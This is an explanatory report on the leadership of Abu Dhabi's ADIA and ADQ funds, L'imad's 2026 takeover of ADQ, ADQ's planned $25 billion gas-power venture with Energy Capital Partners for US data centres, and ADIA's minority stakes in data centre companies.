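# The leaders of ADIA and ADQ and their funds' investments in AI infrastructure

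## Who leads the two funds, and what happened to ADQ in 2026

The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) and ADQ are sovereign wealth funds (government-owned investment funds) of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the one with most of the oil. Both funds have invested in, or pledged money for, the data centres and power plants that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on. ADIA has done this through stakes in infrastructure and technology companies, and ADQ chiefly through a $25 billion power partnership with the US firm Energy Capital Partners. In January 2026 L'imad, a newer Abu Dhabi fund, took over ADQ. ADIA kept its leaders, but ADQ's chief executive left for another firm, and Abu Dhabi's crown prince, who chairs L'imad, gained oversight of ADQ's assets.

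### Two funds with different jobs

The government founded ADIA in 1976. According to IFSWF's *ADIA 2025* (2025), ADIA's self-assessment for the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, the government gives the fund money, largely from oil, that it does not need for its budget or other funding commitments. ADIA invests that money for the emirate's future welfare and must make it available when the government runs short. As a rule, it does not invest in the UAE. Between 45 and 60 per cent of its portfolio is in North America, and slightly less than half of the portfolio tracks market indexes.

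ADIA does not disclose its total assets. The press mostly uses estimates by Global SWF, a consultancy that tracks state investors. Gulf Daily News reported nearly $1.2 trillion in January 2026, and The National reported $1.1 trillion that September in *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Adia says tech remains major investment theme* (2026). Because both figures are outside estimates, the difference is weak evidence that ADIA lost money. The rating agency Fitch started from the government's balance sheet instead, and put Abu Dhabi's net foreign assets, most of them ADIA's, at 291 per cent of the emirate's annual output at the end of 2025.

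ADIA is a global portfolio investor, while ADQ owned and steered companies, many of them at home. Abu Dhabi created ADQ in 2018 as the Abu Dhabi Developmental Holding Company, and it took its current name in 2020. Global SWF describes it as a low-profile local state-owned company in its early days. The government repeatedly gave it stakes in prominent businesses, and it also began to buy stakes abroad, including 45 per cent of the agricultural merchant Louis Dreyfus. By January 2026 its holdings included Etihad Airways, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Company and the Abu Dhabi stock exchange, and Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026) gave its size as $263 billion.

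ADIA and ADQ are easy to confuse with two other Abu Dhabi investors, Mubadala and MGX. Mubadala invests in growth industries in the UAE and abroad. It managed $385 billion at the end of 2025, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Mubadala records growth in assets, returns and deployments in 2025*. MGX, which Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 founded in 2024, specialises in AI and is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

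### Who decides what at ADIA

The 1981 law that governs ADIA gives its chairman and managing director different roles. The board, led by the chairman, sets the strategy and decides how much risk the fund should take for what return. It meets periodically and normally stays out of daily business. The managing director has "sole responsibility" for carrying out the strategy and, according to IFSWF's text, for "all decisions related to investments".

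A planning department proposes how to divide the money among more than two dozen asset classes and sub-categories. The proposal goes to the Investment Committee, which the managing director chairs, and then to the managing director himself for final approval. If he approves it, each investment department receives its allocation, looks for deals and recommends them. A separate evaluation division gives its own view of the proposed deals.

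Sheikh Hamed bin Zayed is ADIA's managing director, so formally he, or someone he has delegated to, decides whether to take a stake in a data centre company. He has been in the post for a long time. ADIA's *Board of Directors* already listed him as managing director when Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed, the previous ruler of Abu Dhabi, was chairman. Sheikh Hamed and the present ruler and UAE president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, are both sons of the UAE's founder, Sheikh Zayed.

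ADIA's chairman is another of the founder's sons, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser. He also chairs First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest, according to Zawya's *Sheikh Tahnoun is the chairman of UAE's $790bln wealth fund ADIA*, as well as MGX and the listed conglomerate International Holding Company (IHC), according to Semafor. A purchase by MGX is not a purchase by ADIA, even though he chairs both, and under ADIA's rules the chairman does not pick investments. Published rules can't show how much informal influence a deputy ruler has over the managers below him.

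ADIA's claims to independence also need qualification. ADIA maintains in *Disciplined approach to investing* that it invests without reference to the government and cannot see what other Abu Dhabi-owned investors are doing. Yet the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, a state body created in 2020, appoints ADIA's board and may give the fund directions on investment controls and borrowing. By law, the ruler chairs this council and the crown prince is vice-chairman (Abu Dhabi Media Office, *Khalifa bin Zayed issues law to establish Supreme Council*). ADIA's board also shares members with L'imad's. Jassem Al Zaabi, who runs L'imad, attended ADIA's first board meeting of 2026 (The National, 2026). At least one member of ADIA's board therefore knows L'imad's plans, though the fund's analysts may well not.

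### Alsuwaidi's seven years at ADQ

Sheikh Tahnoon also chaired ADQ, and Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi ran it as its founding managing director and chief executive. Alsuwaidi has a degree in accounting and came from Mubadala, where he had handled investments in fields from mining to technology. ADQ's leadership page also listed him as chairman of the power and water utility TAQA and of AD Ports, deputy chairman of the renewable energy company Masdar, and a director of the nuclear company and of ADNOC Gas. While running ADQ, one of the emirate's largest investors, he was also the UAE's minister of investment.

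When he left, his new employer credited him with tripling ADQ's assets to more than $263 billion, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's Lunate appoints former chief executive of ADQ as chairman* (2026). The figure is a fair measure of ADQ's size but a poor measure of how well it invested, because part of the growth came from companies the government transferred to the fund. ADQ and Mubadala also received the largest shares of Abu Dhabi's 2025 budget surplus, according to Fitch.

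### The takeover, by date

L'imad had been publicly known for about three months when it took over ADQ. It grew out of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance and made its first public deal in October 2025, buying 42.54 per cent of the property company Modon from IHC (The National, *L'imad Holding, Abu Dhabi's fourth investment pillar, will be economic diversifier*, 2026). It then joined the investors behind Paramount's hostile bid for Warner Bros. Discovery.

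On 12 January 2026 the Supreme Council formed L'imad's board, with Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the president's eldest son, as chairman. Aletihad's *Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs issues a resolution to form* (2026) lists Al Zaabi as managing director and chief executive. On 29 January the asset manager Lunate announced that Alsuwaidi had left ADQ and would become Lunate's executive chairman and managing partner. The next day the Supreme Council put all of ADQ's assets and investments under L'imad. According to Aletihad's *Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs issues resolution to consolidate* (2026), the combined group had 25 investment companies and platforms and more than 250 subsidiaries.

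ADQ remained a legal entity but lost its place as a separate fund directly under the Supreme Council. In September 2026, MEED's *L'imad inches closer towards AD Ports full ownership* (2026) still described L'imad as owning 75.42 per cent of AD Ports "through its subsidiary ADQ". According to UAE Perspectives, ADQ's US ventures, including the one with Energy Capital Partners, went to L'imad with the rest.

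Al Zaabi already knew these assets from sitting on ADQ's board and executive committee. He also chairs the Department of Finance and is vice-chairman of the UAE central bank, according to The Circuit's *L'Imad takes over ADQ in shake-up of Abu Dhabi wealth funds*. The finance post is important here. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Builds a New Deal Machine Around Its Crown Prince* (2026), which Bumfrey (2026) reposted in full on a blog as *Abu Dhabi builds new deal machine*, cites unnamed sources who call Al Zaabi key to deciding which state entities receive the emirate's oil money.

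The top posts did not change in the following months. Sheikh Tahnoon chaired ADIA's first board meeting of the year, and Sheikh Hamed spoke as managing director when ADIA released its annual report in September. Aletihad's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed chairs board meeting of L'IMAD* (2026) reported that Sheikh Khaled chaired L'imad's board on 4 July and that Al Zaabi still led its management, now as managing director and group chief executive. Days later, Al Bayan's *«لِعماد» يعيد هيكلة صفوفه وينظم محفظته الاستثمارية* (2026) reported that L'imad was reorganising the executive ranks below Al Zaabi and parts of its portfolio.

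| Fund | Chairman | Managing director | Assets, and whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADIA | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Sheikh Hamed bin Zayed | About $1.1 trillion (Global SWF's estimate) |
| Mubadala | Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed | Khaldoon Al Mubarak | $385 billion (Mubadala) |
| ADQ, until January 2026 | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi | $263 billion (Lunate's statement) |
| L'imad, with ADQ | Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed | Jassem Al Zaabi | About $300 billion (Global SWF's estimate) |

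The estimate for L'imad comes from Global Finance's *Abu Dhabi Power Play*.

### Alsuwaidi at Lunate

Lunate, which opened in 2023, manages about $115 billion and aims to more than double that within five years. The Circuit calls it a unit of Chimera Investment, which Sheikh Tahnoon controls, but Semafor names Chimera and ADQ as its anchor limited partners, meaning large early investors that leave management to the firm. On either account, Alsuwaidi moved from one institution with ties to Sheikh Tahnoon to another.

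Before Alsuwaidi took over, Lunate had already invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. In 2025, still before his arrival, it was also weighing an investment of up to $1 billion in MGX, according to The Circuit's *Lunate aims at AI + Aramco mulls asset sale*. It is unclear whether Lunate has made new investments in AI infrastructure since he took over.

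### A merger for scale, or a transfer of power

The government's stated reason for the merger was scale. The Supreme Council wanted a "sovereign investment powerhouse with a diversified asset base" that would build national champions, large local companies able to compete abroad, in sectors such as energy, ports, aviation and health care. L'imad's actions since then fit that description reasonably well. In July, its board approved a single framework for energy and utilities, urban development, ports and logistics, aviation and industry. Finance Middle East's *L'imad Holding Outlines Investment and Operational Framework* (2026) reported that L'imad bought another investor 2PointZero's entire stake in TAQA. L'imad also set up a $30 billion infrastructure platform with the US asset manager BlackRock and Singapore's state investor Temasek, which EnterpriseAM's *The quiet Abu Dhabi power player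 now steering USD 300 bn* connects with Al Zaabi's rise.

Scale does not explain why L'imad took over ADQ, though. If size had been the only aim, ADQ, the older and far larger fund, could have absorbed L'imad, which still had no website in early February. Putting ADQ under L'imad settled who would be chairman. The overlap that the takeover removed was only a few months old, since Abu Dhabi had three large funds before L'imad appeared and has three again now.

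Outside observers mostly saw the merger as a transfer of influence to the crown prince. One press report called it a "generational shift of investment influence" to him, and Bumfrey (2026) reposted that report in *Abu Dhabi folds assets worth $263bn into new wealth fund* on the day of the merger. Andreas Krieg, a lecturer at King's College London, told Bloomberg much the same, and described the shift as part of a movement of power beyond the president and his full brothers, who include Sheikh Tahnoon. L'Orient Today's *In Abu Dhabi, a new generation to lead a sovereign wealth fund* went further, saying the change effectively sidelined Sheikh Tahnoon. It also cited the precedent of Mubadala, which Abu Dhabi created in 2002 for the current president when his father was ruler.

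Part of this is well supported. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chaired ADQ, was not among the directors at L'imad's July meeting, and the government did not mention him when it announced the takeover. The Modon purchase also moved a large asset from a company he chairs to one the crown prince chairs. But that was a sale, for about $7 billion according to The Circuit, and IHC said it was meant to avoid having too much in one sector, so it is hard to count as a loss for him.

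Sheikh Tahnoon still chairs ADIA, which on Global SWF's numbers is more than three times the size of the enlarged L'imad, and he keeps MGX, so "sidelined" is too strong. He also chairs the Investment Affairs Council, a body under the Supreme Council. In June 2026 the council reviewed the first-quarter results of ADIA, Mubadala, L'imad and the state oil company at a meeting attended by the crown prince, Sheikh Hamed and Al Zaabi, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs Investment Affairs Council meeting* (2026). He had also chaired a meeting when ADQ was still on the list, according to the Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs meeting of Investment Affairs Council*. So L'imad's results still come before him, even though he no longer chairs the fund that owns ADQ's assets. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Al Zaabi is close to both the president and Sheikh Tahnoon,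 which makes him an odd choice for anyone trying to cut Sheikh Tahnoon out.

The shift may matter more for how Abu Dhabi invests new oil revenue than for the wealth it already holds. ADIA is by far the larger fund, but ADQ was already among the main recipients of the 2025 surplus, and Bloomberg's sources expected L'imad, the crown prince's fund, to receive more of the emirate's surplus oil revenue in the coming years.

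## ADQ's $25 billion power partnership with Energy Capital Partners

When L'imad took over ADQ, it inherited a plan to build power plants for American data centres. ADQ had signed the agreement in Washington on 19 March 2025 with Energy Capital Partners (ECP), a US private equity firm that owns power plants and belongs to the London-listed Bridgepoint group. Each partner takes half of the venture. Energy Capital Partners (2025) announced that the two planned to invest more than $25 billion in projects totalling 25 gigawatts (GW) and expected to put in $5 billion between them at the start. Most of the money would go into new gas-fired plants in the US, though some could go to other countries.

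One gigawatt can power at least 700,000 homes, according to a rule of thumb in Axios' *UAE, U.S. partnership to invest to power data centers*, so the full plan would match the needs of more than 17 million. The power is intended for data centres, hyperscalers (companies such as Amazon and Google that run very large cloud computing services) and other heavy users of electricity.

### Why the partners signed

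Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi, then ADQ's chief executive, presented the venture as an infrastructure investment. He said the spread of AI had created "attractive opportunities" to supply data centres with power, and that ADQ already knew how to invest in utilities and work with long-term partners. Doug Kimmelman, ECP's founder and executive chairman, said AI would drive US growth, "but not unless ample new electricity supplies are developed", and that building them would take patient capital. A government-owned fund can provide such capital more easily than most investors. ECP contributed operating experience, having owned, controlled or operated more than 83 GW of US generation over two decades.

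The signing was also a political event. Gulf Construction reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Jassem Al Zaabi attended. Al Zaabi, now L'imad's chief, was then ADQ's vice-chairman. Sheikh Tahnoon, ADQ's chairman at the time, was visiting the US that week. Kimmelman told Axios that the Trump administration's support for fossil fuel plants and pipelines had changed the environment "dramatically" in the venture's favour. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the US over ten years, and UAE Preferred's *Abu Dhabi Consolidates ADQ Under New Fund* (2026) predicts that L'imad will play a key role in that investment. Both governments therefore had a reason to want a large figure announced well before anyone had chosen a site.

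### How a data centre gets its own power plant

Data centres usually buy electricity from the grid, but a large new one may wait years for a connection while the grid operator studies the extra demand and utilities build lines and substations. A captive power plant, built near one large customer mainly to supply it, shortens or avoids that wait.

The Kilby project in west Texas is a current example, though ADQ and ECP have no announced part in it. Joulent, the power development arm of the investment firm Engine No. 1, is working with the oil company Chevron on a 2.67 GW gas plant next to a Microsoft data centre. Such a project begins with an order for turbines and land with access to a gas pipeline. Joulent's chief financial officer told Argus that buying the turbines and high-voltage equipment early was "critical" to winning the deal. The customer signs a long-term contract for the electricity,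 and the developer can borrow against that promised income.

Once the plant is running, burning gas spins a turbine connected to a generator. In the more efficient combined-cycle design, the hot exhaust also makes steam, which drives another turbine. The electricity then travels a short distance to the data centre. Kilby will start without any connection to the local grid. A plant without a grid connection needs spare units in case a turbine fails, which adds to the cost. A later grid connection could provide backup and a way to sell surplus power.

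Speed is the main attraction for hyperscalers. Hecate, a US energy developer, told S&P Global that it could put data centres on the sites of its planned power plants and so bypass the grid connection process. Servers also need continuous power because they run day and night. Kimmelman told Axios that data centres need the predictability of gas, which renewables and storage could "selectively" supplement.

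Data centres can use modular gas engines instead of large turbines. AB Energy has secured about 2 GW of gas-engine capacity for five data centre projects in Texas and Oklahoma, according to Enerdata's *AB Energy secures 2 GW of power projects for data centres* (2026). The ADQ venture will have to compete for customers with suppliers like AB Energy.

### Does additionality protect other customers?

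Kimmelman argued that building new plants would protect ordinary consumers. "What we don't want to do is be taking power off of the grid," he told Axios, because that could affect reliability and prices. He used the term "additionality" for the venture's approach of adding new generating capacity instead.

This argument is sound on grid capacity, because a data centre that has its own power plant and no grid connection can't use up the grid's spare power. US policy has moved in the same direction. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced a data centre campus in Kentucky with its own new generation and storage, and linked the design to President Trump's "Ratepayer Protection Pledge".

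Captive plants still buy the same fuel as other consumers, however. Modern combined-cycle plants producing 25 GW around the clock would burn a little under 4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, roughly 4 per cent of US consumption. Households heat with gas and grid power stations burn it, so a higher gas price could raise heating and electricity bills even if the data centres never drew power from the grid. Kimmelman expected the venture to "spur production of natural gas". The effect on prices could be small if drilling and pipelines keep pace with demand, but if they lag, other customers will pay part of the cost.

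Turbine supply is a more awkward problem for the claim, and ECP's own portfolio suggests that demand is strong. One of its funds bought ProEnergy, a company that made modular turbines and owned gas plants, for about $1.2 billion. It then sold the plants for the same amount and kept the turbine business. When Bridgepoint (2026) presented its annual results in March, its chief executive, Raoul Hughes, said the turbine business had grown tenfold in ECP's first year of ownership. In July, Bridgepoint's *Successful fundraising and 78% growth in underlying EBITDA increase confidence* (2026) reported "very strong growth in the order book" for the business. If manufacturers have no free slots, selling a turbine to a data centre means a utility has to wait for one. The grid would then go without some of the capacity the data centre gained, at least for a few years. ProEnergy might help the ADQ venture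 get equipment, but ECP has not announced a supply deal between them.

Additionality here means building extra gas plants, which does not reduce emissions. In climate policy, the term usually refers to emission cuts that would not have happened otherwise. At full output, 25 GW of efficient gas plants would emit about 75 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, around 5 per cent of current US power sector emissions, before counting methane leaks from wells and pipelines. The net increase would probably be smaller, because data centres that used grid power instead would also cause existing gas and coal plants to run more. But new gas plants can run for decades, long after the rush to connect data centres has passed.

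### What $25 billion would buy

An equal share of the initial $5 billion is $2.5 billion, about 1 per cent of the $263 billion in assets that ADQ had when L'imad took it over. The $5 billion is a fifth of the planned total. The partners described the remaining $20 billion only as a plan and gave no schedule for providing it. ECP put the total at "more than" $25 billion, but *NJ Energy Firm Partners With UAE on Planned $25B Investment in Power*, published by ENR, put it at "as much as" $25 billion.

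$25 billion for 25 GW works out to $1,000 per kilowatt, which looks low for North America. Proctor (2026), in *New Gas-Fired Power Plant in Alberta Will Serve Data Center Development*, reports that a Canadian consortium plans a $3.2 billion, 932-megawatt combined-cycle plant for a data centre development in Alberta. That is about $3,400 per kilowatt, or around US$2,500 if the $3.2 billion is in Canadian dollars.

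Buyers in the US are paying more than $1,000 per kilowatt even for used plants. In January 2026, ECP agreed to sell Talen Energy three gas plants, held under the name Cornerstone, for $3.45 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Private Equity Wins Big Flipping Natural Gas Plants in AI Race* (2026). Bridgepoint gives their capacity as 2.6 GW, which makes the price about $1,330 per kilowatt. Part of that price is for having power immediately, but Talen would have had little reason to pay it if it could quickly build new plants for $1,000 per kilowatt.

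Costs are lower in Abu Dhabi. ADQ's utility TAQA and its partners reached financial close in November 2026 on a 2.6 GW gas plant costing $2.1 billion, according to Enerdata's *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close* (2026).

| Gas plants | Price | Capacity | Price per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADQ and ECP's plan, mainly new plants in the US | $25 billion or more | 25 GW | About $1,000 |
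| Taweelah C, new, Abu Dhabi | $2.1 billion | 2.6 GW | About $800 |
| Cornerstone, used, US | $3.45 billion | 2.6 GW | About $1,330 |
| Greenlight, new, Alberta | $3.2 billion, possibly Canadian | 0.93 GW | About $3,400, or $2,500 if Canadian |

At the Alberta plant's cost per gigawatt, 25 GW would cost $63 billion to $86 billion, and $25 billion would pay for only 7 to 10 GW.

Borrowing is the most likely explanation for the gap. Hughes told analysts that ECP's fund had invested roughly $500 million in Cornerstone, while Bloomberg Law's sources put the purchase price of the assets at $2.3 billion, so lenders or other investors must have provided most of it. If ADQ and ECP's $25 billion covered 40 per cent of the cost and debt covered the rest, the total would be $62.5 billion, or $2,500 per kilowatt. But the announcement's phrase "total capital investments" reads more naturally as the whole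 cost.

The partners may also have counted on cheaper projects. Their mandate includes expansions, which may cost less because an existing site may already have a pipeline and power lines. Or 25 GW may be an ambition, since exactly one gigawatt per billion dollars looks more like a choice of round numbers than the total from a list of projects.

### No named plant after 20 months

Kimmelman told Axios in March 2025 that the first project would come online in about three years, or early 2028. He named Texas and Ohio as good candidates, because a project needs helpful state regulation, access to gas and skilled energy workers. By early December 2026, neither partner appeared to have named a plant, a site, a customer or a lender for the venture.

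Bridgepoint's reporting is the best place to look, since it owns ECP and has reason to advertise a success. In Bridgepoint's *Annual Report & Accounts 2025* (2026), Hughes's review of the year's infrastructure business covers a data centre project with the investment firm KKR and several plant sales, but does not mention ADQ. At the March results presentation, Citi analyst Nicholas Herman asked for guidance on "the KKR and ADQ partnerships". Hughes explained how the KKR partnership worked, then said he had probably answered the question. He and the finance chief did not mention the ADQ venture in their half-year statements in July, and nobody raised it when Bridgepoint (2026) took analysts' questions on 17 July.

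This makes it unlikely that the venture had financed a large plant by the summer of 2026. It is much weaker evidence about early work that developers often keep private, such as land options, talks with customers or places in the queue for turbines. Hughes said the KKR projects "take quite a while to put together". ADQ's change of owner and the Gulf conflict in early 2026 could also have slowed decisions, although Hughes said investors from the region were still making new commitments to Bridgepoint's funds.

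The 2028 date now looks hard to meet with a large plant. Competitive Power Ventures signed a state loan for a 1,350-megawatt gas plant in west Texas in October 2025 and expects the plant to produce power in 2029, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan* (2025). If ADQ and ECP financed a plant in early 2027, it would start around 2030 on a similar timetable. Smaller modular units might be faster.

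### What ECP does without ADQ

A few months before the ADQ agreement, ECP formed a $50 billion partnership with KKR, which covers data centres as well as the power for them. Its investments are separate from ADQ's $25 billion. The KKR partnership announced its first project, a 190-megawatt data centre campus in Bosque County, Texas, in July 2025. In March 2026 Hughes believed another was "relatively imminent". He explained that KKR and ECP approach hyperscalers together, and that ECP invests from its main fund and can raise more money through separate accounts when a project is too large for the fund alone.

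ECP's main fund, ECP VI, raised $8.1 billion, according to Bridgepoint's *Energy Capital Partners (ECP) completes $8.1 billion fundraise for ECP VI*. Its investors include sovereign wealth funds, which Bridgepoint does not name. The fund has so far agreed to buy the energy distributor DCC and the nuclear services company EnergySolutions, and has taken part in buying Grain LNG, a British gas import terminal. These are existing businesses, whereas the ADQ venture is supposed to build new plants.

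ECP's most profitable sales also added no generating capacity. It sold the power company Calpine to Constellation Energy in January 2026 at a value of $33 billion including debt, and it agreed to sell Cornerstone about five months after buying it. Rising demand has let ECP earn 4.4 times its money on Cornerstone in under a year without the construction risk, so it might be in no hurry to build.

ECP also sold half of Terra-Gen, a US wind, solar and battery company with about 2.4 GW of generation, to Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company. That sale involved operating assets and was separate from ADQ's venture.

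### ADQ's other investments connected with AI

Beyond the ECP venture, ADQ's exposure to AI was mostly indirect. According to Semafor, ADQ was an early investor in Lunate, which gave it a financial interest in OpenAI and CoreWeave but no control over them. L'imad also inherited ADQ's $1.2 billion mining partnership with the US firm Orion Resource Partners, but UAE Preferred does not connect it with AI.

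TAQA is the more substantial case because it is already building. The utility has a 36 billion dirham programme (about $9.8 billion) to meet rising electricity demand and support AI-driven industries in Abu Dhabi, according to Khaleej Times' *Taqa records total net income of Dh7.5 billion for 2025* (2026). The programme includes the 1 GW Al Dhafra gas plant and grid improvements. TAQA's capital spending across all its businesses rose 48 per cent in 2025, to 14.5 billion dirhams, but only some of that is for AI, since the company also supplies homes and desalinates water. Alsuwaidi was still speaking as TAQA's chairman in February 2026, two weeks after he left ADQ.

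As part of the programme, TAQA is also working on a project to meet the data centres' need for steady power by combining 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver 1 GW continuously. The panels' capacity has to be far greater than 1 GW because they must supply customers by day and charge the batteries for the night. Fully charged, the batteries could deliver 1 GW for about 19 hours. ADQ's venture instead chose gas as the main source for its American plants.

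## ADIA's stakes in data centres and in the power they use

ADIA has mostly bought into businesses that other companies already run, whereas ADQ's venture planned to build new power plants. In 2025 ADIA committed $600 million to the Asia-Pacific business of Vantage Data Centers, a US company that builds and runs data centres for hyperscalers. It also owns 40 per cent of Landmark Dividend, a US company that buys land and leases, alongside funds managed by the investment firm DigitalBridge. It has made another investment of more than $200 million linked to American data centres already in operation, and one of up to $1.5 billion in GLP, a Singapore-based logistics group with data centres in China. None of these investments appears to give ADIA control.

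### Four things a "data centre stake" can mean

An operator builds data centres, finds customers and keeps the servers powered and cooled. Its shareholders share in the profit from every site, including future ones. Much of their return usually comes from growth in the company's value, because a growing operator spends most of its earnings on construction. A small shareholder gets a vote, and a larger one can often negotiate a board seat or a veto over big decisions, such as selling the company.

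An investor in a regional platform owns part of the operator's business in only one region. It earns nothing from the operator's other regions and has no say over them, but a given sum buys a larger share of the regional business than of the whole company.

An investor who buys a share of finished data centres earns rent from the start. The investor avoids the risk that a site never gets power or a tenant, but gives up the profit a developer makes by solving those problems. The operator normally keeps running the buildings, and the co-owners vote on matters such as a sale or new borrowing.

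Whoever owns the land under a data centre, or the lease on that land, collects ground rent from the building's owner. The rent is modest but fairly safe, since an owner who stops paying can lose the building. The rent collector has almost no influence over what happens inside.

ADIA's influence is limited by choice as well as by the size of its stakes. ADIA takes minority stakes in infrastructure, sometimes as one of several partners buying a whole company, and does not seek operational control, according to the property investment publisher IREI.

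| Holding | Kind of stake | Size | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vantage, held before September 2025 | Probably shares in the operator | Not published | Vantage |
| Vantage's Asia-Pacific business | Regional platform | $600 million | ADIA and Vantage |
| Operating US data centres | Probably finished buildings | More than $200 million | ADIA |
| Landmark Dividend | Land and leases | 40 per cent | DigitalBridge and ADIA |
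| GLP, first payment | Shares in a group that includes an operator | $500 million | GLP and ADIA |
| GLP, later payments | The same | Up to $1 billion | Ceiling announced by both, timing only reported |

### $600 million for Vantage in Asia

On 10 September 2025 Vantage Data Centers (2025) announced a $1.6 billion investment in its Asia-Pacific platform. An affiliate of GIC, a Singapore sovereign wealth fund, and a wholly owned subsidiary of ADIA led the round. Both funds had already invested in Vantage, which did not disclose how much they held. A day later ADIA (2025) also described the deal as an investment in the Asia-Pacific platform, so the new money did not buy shares in Vantage as a whole.

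ADIA put $600 million into Vantage's $1.6 billion round, according to *ADIA raises allocations to private equity, financial alternatives in 2025* (Reddy, 2026), a newspaper account of the fund's annual review. Its stake in the business is smaller than its 37.5 per cent share of the round, because the existing shares also count towards the total value. If those shares were worth $2.4 billion before the round, the total afterwards would be $4 billion and ADIA's $600 million would buy 15 per cent. If they were worth $6.4 billion, it would buy 7.5 per cent. Vantage did not publish a valuation, so the actual stake is unknown. GIC may not have provided all of the other $1 billion, since a round it "led" could also include smaller investors.

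Part of the money went to a campus in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The site covers nearly 73 acres, and once Vantage has finished it, its three data centres should together have more than 300 megawatts (MW) of IT capacity, meaning power for computing equipment. Vantage expects Johor to attract customers who would otherwise have gone to Singapore, citing its competitive land and operating costs and government incentives. The campus pipes liquid coolant directly to the chips, which suits AI servers because they run hot.

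According to EnterpriseAM's *Adia, GIC lead USD 1.6 bn investment in Vantage Data Centers*, the campus had belonged to Yondr, a developer backed by ADIA's sister fund Mubadala. In 2025, affiliates of DigitalBridge bought Yondr's portfolio and agreed to transfer the Malaysian assets to Vantage. DigitalBridge's funds were also among Vantage's largest investors, so the same manager was on both sides of the sale. That gave the new investors a reason to check the price, which Vantage did not publish. EnterpriseAM also recalled reports that ADIA would join a $1.6 billion bid by Vantage for Yondr. In the deal it announced, Vantage bought only one Yondr campus and kept the remaining money for growth in the region.

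Including Johor, Vantage counts 1 GW of "operational and planned" IT capacity in Asia-Pacific, but it did not say how much was already running. Johor, which Vantage still had to finish developing, makes up about 30 per cent of the total.

Vantage Data Centers lists the platform's assets as being in Australia, Malaysia, Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong, and it repeated that list in November 2025 when it completed the investment and the Johor purchase. Reddy's account of ADIA's review puts them in Japan, Malaysia and Singapore. Vantage's list is the better one to use. Vantage mentions Singapore as a market that customers can reach from Johor, which may explain why Reddy's account includes it.

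### Landmark Dividend, and SoftBank's purchase of DigitalBridge

In April 2024 DigitalBridge announced that ADIA had completed its purchase of 40 per cent of Landmark Dividend, five months after the partners first announced the deal. Landmark managed more than 5,000 assets in digital infrastructure, wireless communication, outdoor advertising and renewable power. Billboard Insider covered the deal in *ADIA Acquires a 40% Stake in Landmark Dividend* because Landmark buys the leases under billboards. In such a purchase, a landowner sells the right to future rent for a lump sum, and the buyer collects the rent from the company that put up the billboard or phone mast.

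Landmark is therefore only partly a data centre investment. DigitalBridge did not say how much of Landmark's income comes from data centre sites. Khadem AlRemeithi, who heads ADIA's infrastructure department, said the purchase showed the fund's ambition to invest more in US digital infrastructure, a term that also covers phone masts and fibre cables.

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, bought all of DigitalBridge's common stock on 30 September 2026 for about $3.1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *SoftBank completes USD 3.1 bn acquisition of DigitalBridge*. Marc Ganzi remains chief executive and runs DigitalBridge separately from the rest of SoftBank. DigitalBridge manages about $108 billion in assets, according to Baldock (2026) in *SoftBank completes $3.1bn purchase of DigitalBridge*.

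Most of that $108 billion belongs to the investors in DigitalBridge's funds. SoftBank bought the firm that manages the money, so it did not acquire Landmark or Vantage outright. But SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out that firms like DigitalBridge often have a say in the decisions of the companies they invest in, which SoftBank could use to help its other businesses. For example, data centre operators might buy electricity from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, or use more chips based on designs from Arm, in which SoftBank has a majority stake.

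This could be a problem for ADIA, because if Vantage overpaid SB Energy for power, SoftBank would gain and Vantage's other investors would lose. According to 凤凰网's *英媒：孙正义AI雄心超出软银承受能力，拿什么控制“三层蛋糕”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Ganzi's interview with the Financial Times, Ganzi said DigitalBridge would stay independent because it would not become part of SoftBank's balance sheet, but he also said that SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, wanted to control power and data centres through DigitalBridge. There is no sign so far that SoftBank has pushed Landmark or Vantage into a bad contract, and SoftBank's close ties to OpenAI might even bring Vantage customers.

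### Operating data centres in the US, and GLP

ADIA has revealed little about its investment in American data centres. Reddy (2026) reported only that it was worth more than $200 million, that it was "associated with operational data centres", and that ADIA made it alongside an unnamed established industry player. "Associated with" probably means that ADIA owns a share of finished buildings, but it could also mean a loan secured on them. ADIA's infrastructure department does lend. In its 2024 review, ADIA said that the department had pursued private credit as traditional lenders pulled back.

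The GLP deal is larger, but less of it concerns data centres. Caillavet (2025) reported in *ADIA to Invest Up to $1.5B in GLP* that ADIA agreed in August 2025 to invest up to $1.5 billion, starting with $500 million. GLP has since confirmed in a filing that it received the first $500 million. An unnamed source in EnterpriseAM's *Adia to invest up to USD 1.5 bn* said the rest was due within months, but it is unclear whether ADIA has paid it. ADIA had invested in GLP's funds for years, but this was the first time it bought shares in the group.

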